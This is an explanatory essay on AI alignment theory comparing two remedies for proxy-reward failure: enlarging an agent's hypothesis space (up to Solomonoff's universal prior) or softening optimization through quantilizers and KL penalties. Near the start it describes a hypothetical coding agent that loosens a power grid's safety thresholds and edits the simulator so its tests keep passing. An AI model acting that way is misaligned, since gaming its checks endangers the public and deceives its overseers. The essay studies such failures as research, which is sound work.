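# Enlarging the Hypothesis Space or Optimizing Less Hard When the Model Omits the Truth

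## What goes wrong when an optimizer's model omits the truth, and what are the two remedies?

An optimizer is a system that searches through possible actions for one that scores well on some measure. In much of artificial intelligence, designers choose the measure, and training or planning pushes the system towards behavior that raises its score. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they use an approximation, called the *proxy reward*. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxy reward for large language models comes from human annotations, labels that AI systems produce, or programs that check answers automatically. People also rely on proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

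A proxy reward can work well until an agent optimizes it hard. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. The agent scores very well on both measures while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent acting at random would probably have caused minor problems at worst, because getting a code change accepted takes some skill. The designers could patch the reward once they had seen this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too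 many possible tricks to list in advance.

Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces it to Charles Goodhart's remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The *Goodhart effect* is the loss that occurs because choosing the action with the highest proxy reward also selects for errors in the proxy. The 2023 *AISC team report*, from a team at the research program AI Safety Camp, explains that this loss can occur even when the proxy is right on average. If the errors cancel out across all actions, the top-ranked action still probably owes some of its score to an error in its favor, so on average it is worth less than its score.

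*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and a spurious feature a weight of 0.4, and the worst output has the maximum score on the spurious feature. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest reward. As long as the system rarely produces that output, the proxy tracks quality well enough that people have little reason to distrust it.

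### Never having thought of it

An agent that is unsure what its actions will do, or what people value, needs a model. In the standard Bayesian treatment, this model is a *hypothesis space*, the set of descriptions of the world or of human values to which the agent assigns probabilities. Evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it best, but only among those already in the set, so if the true hypothesis is missing, no amount of evidence will add it.

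*Realizability* is the assumption that the true description is in the set and has a probability above zero. Without it, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency*, an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and things to which it gives a 70 percent chance need not happen 70 percent of the time. They also give a reason to expect the assumption to fail, which is that a real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so it cannot hold an exact description of that world, let alone of every way the world might be.

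Missing a hypothesis is different from doubting one. A commuter who hears that rain is as likely as not is uncertain, but can weigh the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against that of getting wet. A homeowner who thinks a fire this year very unlikely may still buy insurance, because even a small chance of a huge loss matters. *Unawareness* means having no hypothesis at all for the possibility. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) gives the example of someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories. De Canson distinguishes the possibilities a person entertains from their confidence in each one. Shifting confidence between novel and poems doesn't add short stories to the possibilities this person considers.

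Being unaware of an event is different from assigning it a probability of zero. Schipper describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information, and *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) shows how the difference affects behavior. A homeowner who is certain there will be no fire ignores any payment that depends on a fire, but cares a great deal about a payment that depends on there being none. If the homeowner is unaware of the possibility of fire, neither payment affects what they choose.

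The familiar story of the cobra bounty shows how an omission from the model leads to harm. A colonial governor in India pays for dead cobras, people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the city ends up with more than it had before. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) read the governor as unaware that anyone might breed snakes. In the governor's model, the bounty has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has a utility of −2, so the bounty is the better choice. In the true model, doing nothing still has a utility of −2, but the bounty has a utility of −5. The governor maximizes correctly given the model and, being certain of it, sees no value in gathering more information before acting.

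### A thousand plans

In a made-up example, an agent must choose one of 1,000 plans. Plan *i* has a proxy reward of *i*/100, so the rewards range from 0.01 to 10. For the first 999 plans, the proxy reward equals the true value. Plan 1,000 also does a *hidden harm* of 200. Hidden harm is the amount by which an action's true value falls short of its proxy reward for reasons the model omits. The agent has no hypothesis in which any plan does such harm.

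At one end of the range of ways to choose, a *maximizer* takes the action with the highest expected score under its model, which here is plan 1,000. At the other end, the *trusted baseline* is a distribution of ordinary actions, often human ones, that people have reason to think safe enough on the whole. Here, each plan is equally likely under the baseline, so the average proxy reward is 5.005 and the harm of 200 occurs one time in a thousand.

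| | Average proxy reward | Average hidden harm | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 | 200 | 10 − 200 = −190 |
| Trusted baseline | 5.005 | 0.2 | 5.005 − 0.2 = 4.805 |

The maximizer does far worse than someone choosing at random, even though its proxy is exactly right for 99.9 percent of the plans. An inspector who checked 100 plans at random would have had a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

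The example is somewhat rigged, because it attaches the harm to the plan with the highest proxy reward. If the harm were attached to plan 500 instead, the maximizer would not choose that plan and would earn its 10, while the baseline would still earn 4.805. Is it reasonable to expect harm where the proxy reward is highest?

Maximizing a proxy sometimes lowers true value, and Neth discusses a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that helps to say when. The theorem covers cases where several features of the world matter, resources are limited, and the proxy tracks only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy then drives every untracked feature to its lowest possible value, because the resources it was using can go to the tracked ones. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, where the true value is *x* + *y* and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. If both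 start at 3, the total is 6. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness raises *x* to about 4.25 and lowers *y* to 0, so the total drops to about 4.25.

That gives some reason to look for hidden harm near the top of the ranking, since raising the score tends to reduce whatever the score leaves out. The overall result isn't always worse, though. Neth points out that from a start of 2 of each, a total of 4, the same push also ends at 4.25, which is a small improvement. In the 1,000-plan case, the result is much worse.

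### Two remedies

One remedy is to enlarge the hypothesis space until it includes the possibility that plan 1,000 does harm, and let the agent go on maximizing with the better model. A designer might try to include everything from the start, for instance with a *universal prior*, which gives every computable hypothesis some probability and favors those with shorter programs. Or the agent might start with a small hypothesis space and expand it, using *novelty detection* to notice when observations do not fit its current model. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) takes the second approach. Its agent begins without some of the factors that matter, adds them when evidence reveals them, and tries to change its existing hypothesis space as little as possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest a related approach for values, in which the agent keeps revising its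 proxy reward by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. These approaches let the agent keep its full power to optimize, but Neth has a practical worry about them. People usually leave a feature out of a proxy because they cannot measure it, so a plan for adding it back should not depend on measuring it.

The other remedy leaves the model alone and weakens the optimization. *Soft optimization* covers any rule that improves on trusted behavior without going all the way to the highest-scoring action. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the trusted baseline, ranked by proxy reward. Another version subtracts a penalty that grows with the *KL divergence* between the agent's behavior and the baseline, a measure of how far the first probability distribution departs from the second. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often do something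 similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version while training it on rewards. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a limit on optimization in general-purpose AI because nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks. A soft optimizer facing the 1,000 plans is unlikely to choose plan 1,000, but it doesn't detect what is wrong with it. It also holds back from good plans that are unusual. Marklund and colleagues prove that the right amount of constraint can beat uninformed behavior, but they still call reducing the risk without losing capability an open problem.

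### What "enlarging is better" could mean

Enlarging the hypothesis space looks like the more principled remedy, because it corrects the mistake while softening works around it. This suggests the strong thesis that enlarging *dominates* softening, meaning that it does at least as well in every case and better in some. But people with this intuition can have quite different claims in mind, and evidence against one may not count against another.

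Taken literally, the thesis is a universal claim that, whatever the truth turns out to be, a maximizer with an enlarged hypothesis space does at least as well as a soft optimizer without one. A single counterexample would refute it, and some enlargements clearly don't help. If the agent with the 1,000 plans adds hypotheses about the weather, it still picks plan 1,000 and still ends up at −190. A defender of the universal claim therefore needs a hypothesis space wide enough to include every relevant hypothesis, and has to show that an agent could have one.

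A more modest *conditional claim* says that enlarging wins whenever the enlarged space contains the truth. This assumes realizability, so cases of continued unawareness no longer count against the claim. Whether containing the truth is enough remains open. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski considers an agent that spreads its probability over many candidate accounts of what people value, one of them correct. Strong optimization of the mixture may sacrifice the correct account entirely if doing so scores well on enough of the others. On Demski's first-pass, worst-case analysis, the correct account needs a probability above one half to be sure of being taken into account at all. Demski expects the problem to be less severe in practice, because plausible candidates should agree about a lot, but a probability above zero still isn't necessarily enough to change the decision.

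The *reproduction claim* is that a maximizer with a better prior could have had any gain that softening brings. (A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from.) On this view, a soft optimizer is acting on doubts about the proxy that somebody should have written into the model. The AI Safety Camp team accepted the underlying point that maximizing expected value is always best for an agent with ideal beliefs about the true value of actions. But the reproduction claim implies only that a suitable prior exists, not that anyone could write it down or compute with it in time to act. The team also observed that a real agent has to maximize under an estimate of the ideal beliefs, and that this estimate is itself a proxy whose errors can bring back the Goodhart effect.

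The universal claim is the strongest of the three, since it implies the other two but does not follow from them. Someone could fully accept the reproduction claim and still choose to build a soft optimizer because they lack the prior that would make it unnecessary.

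## Why might a better prior always beat a softer optimizer?

The case for enlarging the hypothesis space attributes the Goodhart effect, in which maximizing a proxy reward gives disappointing results, to the agent treating high scores as accurate. An agent that knew how reliable each score was could discount the scores accordingly and then fully maximize the discounted values.

### Calibrated beliefs

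The *AISC team report* gives a short proof sketch of this idea. The agent calculates each action's expected true value, given all the proxy rewards it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected value rather than the highest proxy reward. If its beliefs are right, an action's expected value equals its average true value across all the cases in which the agent would see the same proxy rewards. This is also true of the chosen action, so the agent's estimate of its choice is correct on average and the Goodhart effect disappears. A particular choice can still turn out badly, but the agent had no better option given what it knew.

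Suppose, for example, that true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a familiar action, the proxy's error has the same standard deviation, so on average half of the proxy reward is error, and a proxy reward of 2 implies an expected true value of 1. For an exotic action, the error has a standard deviation of 3, so on average only a tenth of the proxy reward is real, and a proxy reward of 5 implies an expected true value of 0.5. A calibrated maximizer therefore picks the familiar action, while a maximizer of the proxy picks the exotic one.

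The AI Safety Camp team found the same pattern in simulations that drew the spread of each action's error at random. Expected true value was highest for actions with modest proxy rewards and fell back towards the average for those with extreme ones. A calibrated maximizer would therefore pass over the actions with the highest proxy rewards, and from outside it would look much like a soft optimizer. In simpler cases it would have no reason to pass over them, because expected true value kept rising with the proxy reward unless extreme errors were both common enough and more common than extreme true values.

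A calibrated agent could always fall back on the policy of an agent with no information, so its expected result can't be worse than that policy's. It would also treat the environment it will act in as further evidence about people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward does worse than one acting with no information, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their theorem doesn't contradict the case for a better prior, because their agent's reward function takes no account of the environment.

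Getting the beliefs is difficult. The team used "ideal" for the beliefs an agent would reach by updating a well-specified prior on everything it knows, but admitted to being confused about what exactly makes beliefs ideal. They also pointed out that the best actions are usually far from the ones designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior where nobody can check it. Adding beliefs about the errors in its beliefs doesn't solve this, because those would contain errors too.

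### Naming the harm

The 1,000 plans show how little the agent may need to know. Suppose it adds a hypothesis, with probability *p*, that plan 1,000 causes a hidden harm of 200. The plan's expected value drops from 10 to 10 − 200*p*. Plan 999 still offers 9.99, so the agent switches to it once 200*p* exceeds 0.01, or *p* exceeds 0.00005 (one in 20,000). It then gets 9.99 instead of −190.

No quantilizer can match that. One that picks at random from the top 100 plans has an average proxy reward of 9.505, but it chooses plan 1,000 one time in a hundred, so its average true value is 7.505. The best setting, picking from the top 200 plans, raises this only to 8.005. If the agent's suspicion is false, the agent loses only 0.01 by switching to plan 999.

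The threshold is so low because the second-best plan is almost as good. If the best alternative to plan 1,000 were worth 5, the agent would switch only if its suspicion exceeded 2.5 percent. The agent also has to suspect the right plan. If plan 999 does the harm and the agent suspects only plan 1,000, it switches to plan 999 and gets −190.01. The quantilizer still averages 7.505, whichever of the top 100 plans is harmful.

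### Knowing that something is missing

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked what a maximizer would do if it knew it was leaving things out but not which things. The model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) has 1,005 variables that people might care about, all of which start at 0 and can only rise. The agent knows that five particular variables matter and that people care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, with diminishing returns, so spending 200 on a variable raises it to about 14.

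If the proxy reward is the average of the five known variables, the agent spends 200 on each of them and nothing on the rest. Armstrong then changed the objective to the expected average of whichever of the 105 variables matter. The agent still prioritized the five known variables but also spent something on the others, since each had a one in ten chance of mattering. To make the trade-offs harder, Armstrong made between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much spending to reach the same level. The agent left the stiff ones barely above 0.

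Armstrong wasn't satisfied with this, because people may lose a great deal if even one thing they care about is missing. The next version used the expected *minimum* of the 105 variables, so an outcome was only as good as the most neglected thing that mattered. When there were few stiff variables, the agent mostly gambled that none of them mattered. That gamble succeeds 90 percent of the time with one stiff variable, about 35 percent with ten, and a little over 1 percent with forty. With forty, the agent had to look after essentially all 1,005 variables, which Armstrong considered much closer to what people would want.

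This shows well that maximizing and caution can go together. It shows less clearly what a better prior can do, because the agent has the same beliefs about which variables matter whether its objective uses the average or the minimum. The extra caution came from a designer who already knew that neglecting one variable could be disastrous and chose the objective accordingly. Armstrong also gave the agent its list of 1,000 candidates, and acknowledged that drawing up such a list would be hard in practice, as would handling variables that people might want either high or low. One commenter objected that hard optimization can change how the known variables relate to what people want. Armstrong replied that an agent would become more conservative if it expected such a change and its utility function allowed for it.

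An agent might be able to learn how much its designers have left out. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) imagined a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. The designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby. The robot avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but forgot to mention. Armstrong suggested that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. Suppose it estimates from other labeled examples that people value one object in six, with a penalty of 10 for running over a valued object. Then its best route runs over two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

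The designers' own estimates may be too low. In Armstrong's example, people value one object in three. The designers first tell the robot that the fraction is one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many things, then to one in six, and stop there. The robot can infer that they keep underestimating, so it goes straight to an estimate of one in three and plans a route that risks only one object.

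I find no comparable trick for a soft optimizer, which has no estimate to correct.

The approach depends on the robot already tracking the right quantity, here the share of objects that matter. Armstrong acknowledged that people had not always thought of the complexity of human values as something to estimate, and that an agent would need a model that could represent every such kind of uncertainty. Armstrong concluded that if the agent had such a model and used it properly, no Goodhart problem would remain.

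### Turning caution into beliefs

Armstrong generalized the argument in 2021 in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, which compares two ways of handling many candidate utility functions, each a possible measure of how good outcomes are for people. A Bayesian agent maximizes the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by probability, while a more conservative agent maximizes the lowest score that any candidate gives.

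The conservative rule can be absurdly cautious. Suppose there are 10^24 variables, exactly one of which is essential, and nobody knows which. The conservative agent avoids letting any of them fall below zero, as if each were certain to be the essential one. If one has already fallen below zero, the agent will give up nearly everything else of value for a tiny chance of restoring it. The Bayesian agent, by contrast, weighs each possible loss by its probability.

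Someone who prefers the conservative rule may suspect that the Bayesian average handles some trade-offs terribly, or may know a theorem that limits how badly the conservative rule can go wrong. Armstrong replies that a designer who has such a reason can use it to improve the average, by asking how bad the problem is and what would be worth giving up to avoid it. He described the argument as not fully proven. It extends easily to soft optimization, where it adds a method to the reproduction claim. A designer who makes an agent pick from the top tenth of plans presumably thinks that the very best-looking plans are more likely to hide harm, and could instead lower those plans' expected values by a suitable amount and let the agent maximize.

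To follow the recipe, a designer must be able to state the reason and estimate roughly how much it matters. Armstrong considered the possibility that people are too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, which would make the cruder rule safer in practice. Ideally the AI would allow for that bias too, but perhaps nobody can program it to.

Armstrong also conceded that the Goodhart problem remains whenever the model omits a key variable. If an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining the two will add happiness to the target. Miscategorizing a variable, for example by leaving a necessity off the list of necessities, can do similar damage. Getting the probabilities somewhat wrong usually does less harm to the Bayesian average, since it mostly rescales parts of the objective. Neth notes that even a whole set of proxies can miss features that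 nobody can measure.

### Wald's theorem

Statistical decision theory seems to give the case for dominance a more rigorous foundation. It considers a set of possible states of the world and decision rules that say what to do, possibly at random, after each observation. A rule's *risk* in a state is its expected loss there. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in some. It is *Bayes* if it minimizes the average risk under some prior over the states.

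Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved under some weak conditions that for any rule that isn't Bayes, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state. Such results are called complete class theorems. The simplest version requires a finite number of states, a lower bound on risk, and a set of achievable risks that includes its own lower boundary, which ensures that best rules exist. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give an example with no best rule. The agent picks any number above 0 and up to 1, and its loss is that number, so it can always do better by halving its choice.

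Duanmu and Roy explain that with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is Bayes, and every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each state positive probability. This match fails when the unknown state can be any point in Euclidean space. Strong conditions can restore it, such as continuous risks on a state space that is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores it without conditions on the decision problem, but only by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number.

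The finite version is enough for the 1,000 plans. Suppose first that there are only two states, one in which plan 1,000 is harmless and one in which it does the harm of 200. The quantilizer that picks from the top 100 plans averages 9.505 in the harmless state and 7.505 in the harmful one. Always choosing plan 999 gives 9.99 in both, so the quantilizer is inadmissible here and the better-informed maximizer does better in both states.

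Now suppose there are 1,001 states, one in which no plan does harm and one for each plan that might. Always choosing plan 999 is no longer better in every state, because it gives −190.01 in the state where plan 999 is harmful. The quantilizer is now admissible, as the following prior shows. Plan 1,000 is harmful with probability 0.005, plan 999 with probability 0.00495, and so on down in equal steps to 0.00005 for plan 901. These probabilities add up to about 0.25, which leaves plenty for the state without harm and a little for each lower plan. Each of the top 100 plans then has an expected value of exactly 9 and every lower plan has less, so choosing at random from the top 100 maximizes expected value.

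That supports the reproduction claim, but it supports dominance less than it might appear to. The prior came from working backwards from the soft rule. An agent that held it would be indifferent between the top 100 plans, so it could just as well choose plan 1,000 every time. Always choosing plan 1,000 is also admissible, since no other rule earns 10 when no plan does harm. Wald's theorem therefore does not distinguish a reckless maximizer from a careful one. It also leaves out the effort of finding the better rule, and it compares rules only across the states on the list, while an unaware agent's problem is that its list omits the harmful state.

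### Demski's objections

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) is partly a response to Armstrong. Demski had previously claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes at least the simple kind of Goodhart effect in the calibrated-belief argument, but he retracted that claim.

Demski first worries that averaging may not help much. If optimizing a nearly right utility function is dangerous, optimizing an average of several may be dangerous too, because the average is just another nearly right function. It may withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but Demski sees that as a difference of degree. Averaging does encourage the agent to hedge, but only weakly. In the comments, Demski gives the example of an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. The agent has no reason to make half of each. If an object that serves as both is inefficient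 to produce, the agent will gamble on whichever product takes fewer resources to make.

In Demski's worst case, the true utility function needs a probability above one half to be safe, because a candidate's probability sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others and doesn't reserve it a share of the resources. Armstrong replied that the worst case arises only if true utility is roughly proportional to resources. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If each candidate's utility is proportional to its share, the agent gives everything to the first. If utility grows with the square root of the share, the second candidate gets about 31 percent. Armstrong had a stronger condition in mind, that true utility falls steeply when a key variable is lost, which would strongly discourage the agent from sacrificing that variable.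 Demski agreed that the argument needs some extra assumption, but hoped to find it in how the agent learns its candidates, since they all have to fit the same data.

Demski also mentioned an alternative in which the agent raises each candidate utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, so it never gains by reducing one of the utilities to zero. A defender of Armstrong could answer that this is still a Bayesian average, because taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. But someone would have to know to use logarithms, just as someone had to know to use the minimum in the 2018 model.

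Hard optimization also makes the unfavorable cases more likely. The candidates mostly agree about familiar plans and disagree about strange ones. There are far more strange plans, so the plan with the highest average score may well be one that most candidates score high and the true one scores very low. A commenter suggested that the agent should ask its overseer whenever the candidates disagree. The same commenter thought that people's real preferences needn't be among the candidates, as long as at least one candidate would veto each plan those preferences would veto. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks, and that the agent will eventually be left with candidates that no available evidence can distinguish. It then optimizes the average of those candidates, and high scores from the others can outweigh a single candidate's veto.

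The calibrated-belief argument assumes that the agent's prior is correct. Bayesians often weaken this assumption to realizability, but Demski points out that without realizability, an agent can repeatedly observe that its estimates were too high, and updating may not fix them. Suppose that options it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A learner designed for calibration would lower all those ratings and might pick an option rated 0.989 instead. That correction is a rule about the agent's own scores, which is hard to express as a hypothesis about the world, so a better prior doesn't obviously reproduce this improvement. But the correction requires a track record, so it gives little protection against extreme plans of a kind the agent has rarely tried.

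Armstrong fully agreed that the approach needs realizability, and proposed to guarantee it by definition. The correct utility function would be whatever a specified procedure constructs from evidence about people, and the set of candidates would be large enough to include every possible result. Armstrong added that the agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem, as long as its preferences would let it recognize a problem when it meets one. Demski still expected a design that doesn't need realizability to be more robust, partly because people may not really have a utility function. Armstrong's definition guarantees that the procedure's output is among the candidates, but not that people would be happy with it. It also covers only values, so it wouldn't help an agent that knows exactly what people want but doesn't know that plan 1,000 will hurt them.

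Demski's last objection concerns adversaries. A driver must choose between two roads, one of which an enemy has mined. If the driver thinks the roads are equally dangerous, he has no reason to prefer either and may settle into always taking the left one. An enemy who learns of this habit will mine the left road every time, but tossing a coin would cut the driver's chance of hitting the mine to half. A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* raised a similar case against Armstrong, in which the driver cannot predict where the enemy will put a limited number of landmines. The sensible approach is then to work out the worst way the enemy could place them and randomize against it, which looks more like the conservative rule than the Bayesian average.

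Armstrong had already admitted that the 2018 model doesn't really deal with adversaries. Demski thinks game theory about adversaries is more or less compatible with Bayesian thinking, but that the simple advice to represent one's uncertainty and maximize leaves it out. Demski likes that quantilization, which is one way of randomizing, allows harder optimization as designers become surer of the utility function. Demski's intuition is that representing uncertainty works the same way, and that an imperfect representation justifies only a limited amount of optimization.

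## Can a universal prior include every possibility?

Relying on a better prior requires realizability, and the most direct way to get it is to start with every hypothesis. The universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, comes close to including them all. It even covers computable laws of physics and theories of human behavior that nobody has thought of yet.

### Building the prior

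An agent sees a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of observation, and must assign a probability to each possible next bit. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every string. The designer picks a *reference machine*, a universal computer that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on that machine.

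The universal prior gives a hypothesis ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. (The weights add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another.) The agent's probability for a string *x* is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it:

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(*x*)

The agent predicts the next bit by dividing the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string so far. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and researchers call the whole method *Solomonoff induction*.

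Suppose the truth is some computable hypothesis μ. It is one term of the sum, and none of the other terms can be negative, so for every string

ξ(*x*) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(*x*).

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives error bounds from this inequality. In the simplest case, the truth is one fixed sequence. The true hypothesis gives probability 1 to everything that happens, so the agent's probability for the whole history never falls below 2^(−K). That probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each bit that occurred. If the agent's error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the actual bit, the errors add up to at most K ln 2, however long the sequence runs.

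If K is 20, for example, the truth starts with a weight of about one in a million, and the agent's total error is at most 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9. The agent can give the bit that comes next a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, since each miss at least halves the product. If K is 1,000, the weight is about 10^−301, but the total error is still at most about 693. Because the bound grows with the length of the program rather than with the odds against it, the agent can spread its probability very thinly and still keep its total error limited. When the truth is itself probabilistic, K ln 2 limits the expected total gap between the agent's probabilities and the true ones, on a suitable squared measure.

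Hutter gives an example of how much omitting one hypothesis can matter. A statistician treats every fraction of black ravens as equally likely and then sees 100 ravens, all black. The claim that every future raven will be black still has a probability of zero, because the prior gave zero probability to a fraction of exactly 1, and no number of black ravens can change that. If the statistician had reserved half the prior for that exact fraction, the claim would now have a probability of 101/102, or about 99 percent. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable fraction, including 1, so it avoids the problem without anyone having to single out that fraction in advance.

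A universal prior also covers hypotheses that nobody has named. General relativity would have had a weight of 2^(−K) before Einstein wrote it down, so a Solomonoff agent would never have needed to add it. Hutter concludes that, at least in theory, there is no need to update the hypothesis space. The agent also wouldn't need a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list.

The prior leaves out truths that no program can compute. Hutter thinks an agent can safely ignore these truths, and shows that it would still predict them about as well as any computable method, apart from a fixed extra loss. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds it hard to evaluate the assumption that nature is computable. But Sterkenburg's main objection concerns the agent, which must be computable for anyone to build it.

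### Why no computer can run it

Computing the weighted sum requires a list of all the computable hypotheses, and no program can produce exactly that list. The mathematician Leonid Levin got around this by admitting programs that may stop producing output, so that their probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. A program can list those, and can approximate their weighted sum from below with estimates that keep getting closer. But a prediction divides one such sum by another, and Sterkenburg proves that the result is only *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell when the guesses have become good.

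The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that no computable predictor could avoid the problem. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it does no better than a coin flip. Yet the sequence is computable because the predictor is, so a program could predict it perfectly.

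Laplace's rule is a simple predictor that estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. We can build a sequence that defeats it by always choosing the bit to which it gives the lower probability, and choosing 0 when there is a tie. The first bit is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next bit is 1. After 01 it gives 1/2, so the next bit is 0, and after 010 it gives 2/5, so the next bit is 1. The sequence continues as 010101 forever, and the rule never learns this simple pattern. Adding a hypothesis for alternating bits fixes this failure, but the improved rule is also computable, so some other sequence defeats it.

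A predictor that averages over all short, fast programs will learn any sequence that one of them can produce, so the sequences that defeat it must come from longer or slower programs. Widening a computable hypothesis space is therefore useful because it makes failures more exotic, but it never eliminates them. An adversary with a copy of the predictor could produce a sequence that defeats it just by running the copy. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument works against predictors that can consult an idealized device for solving otherwise uncomputable problems, such as whether a given program ever halts.

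### The reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that program. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a 20-bit hypothesis may need 1,020 bits on the new machine, and its error bound rises from 13.9 to about 707. The bound is still finite, but the agent may make all those errors at the beginning, so the bound doesn't rule out a single disastrous action.

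Early predictions can be strange. After ten 0s, most people expect another 0. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that on a "gruesome" machine, the program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s may be shorter than the program for endless 0s, so the agent will expect a 1. Hutter concedes that predictions from short strings can be arbitrary, and suggests first giving the agent all our scientific knowledge so that the string is no longer short.

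Another idea is to average over universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies an agent that starts with a weight for each machine and updates the weights as it learns from a dataset. Young proves that the resulting priors are exactly the Solomonoff priors. Someone still has to choose the weights, which amounts to choosing a machine.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of machine by pointing out that priors from different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that the prior is uncomputable by saying that an agent can use an approximation, for instance one that stops searching for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that nobody can give both replies. Putnam showed that for every computable approximation, there is a computable sequence in which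 the approximation gives each next bit a probability of at most one half. The product of these probabilities shrinks to zero, so the approximation rules the sequence out. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, but the theorem about eventual agreement requires that they rule out the same ones.

Neth's example is a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Applied to this predictor, Putnam's recipe produces an endless string of 0s. The predictor gives each 0 a probability of one half, forever, while another computable predictor might give each 0 a probability of 1. Both count as approximations of Solomonoff induction, crude as they are, because Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor does, given a suitable machine and suitable limits on the computation. Designers could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences, but that would be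 a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary. So realizability is still an assumption for an agent that runs on a real computer.

### Good predictions and bad actions

Suppose we ignore computability and give the agent with the 1,000 plans the full universal prior. Its hypothesis space now includes the truth, that plan 1,000 does a hidden harm of 200. On the earlier figures, the agent avoids the plan if it gives this hypothesis a probability above one in 20,000. A 14-bit hypothesis has a probability of one in 16,384, which is just high enough. But singling out one plan from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, unless the machine has a shorter code for "the last one", and that leaves 4 bits to describe the harm.

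A worse problem is that a hypothesis in which plan 1,000 hides a *benefit* of 200 needs a program about as long as one in which it hides a harm. The two hypotheses cancel out, and the agent picks plan 1,000. It would learn from the result, but under the error bound this is one error among many, however much harm it does.

Hutter's agent design, AIXI, maximizes expected reward under a universal prior over environments. An environment is a rule for what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, so the effects of a bad prior can last forever.

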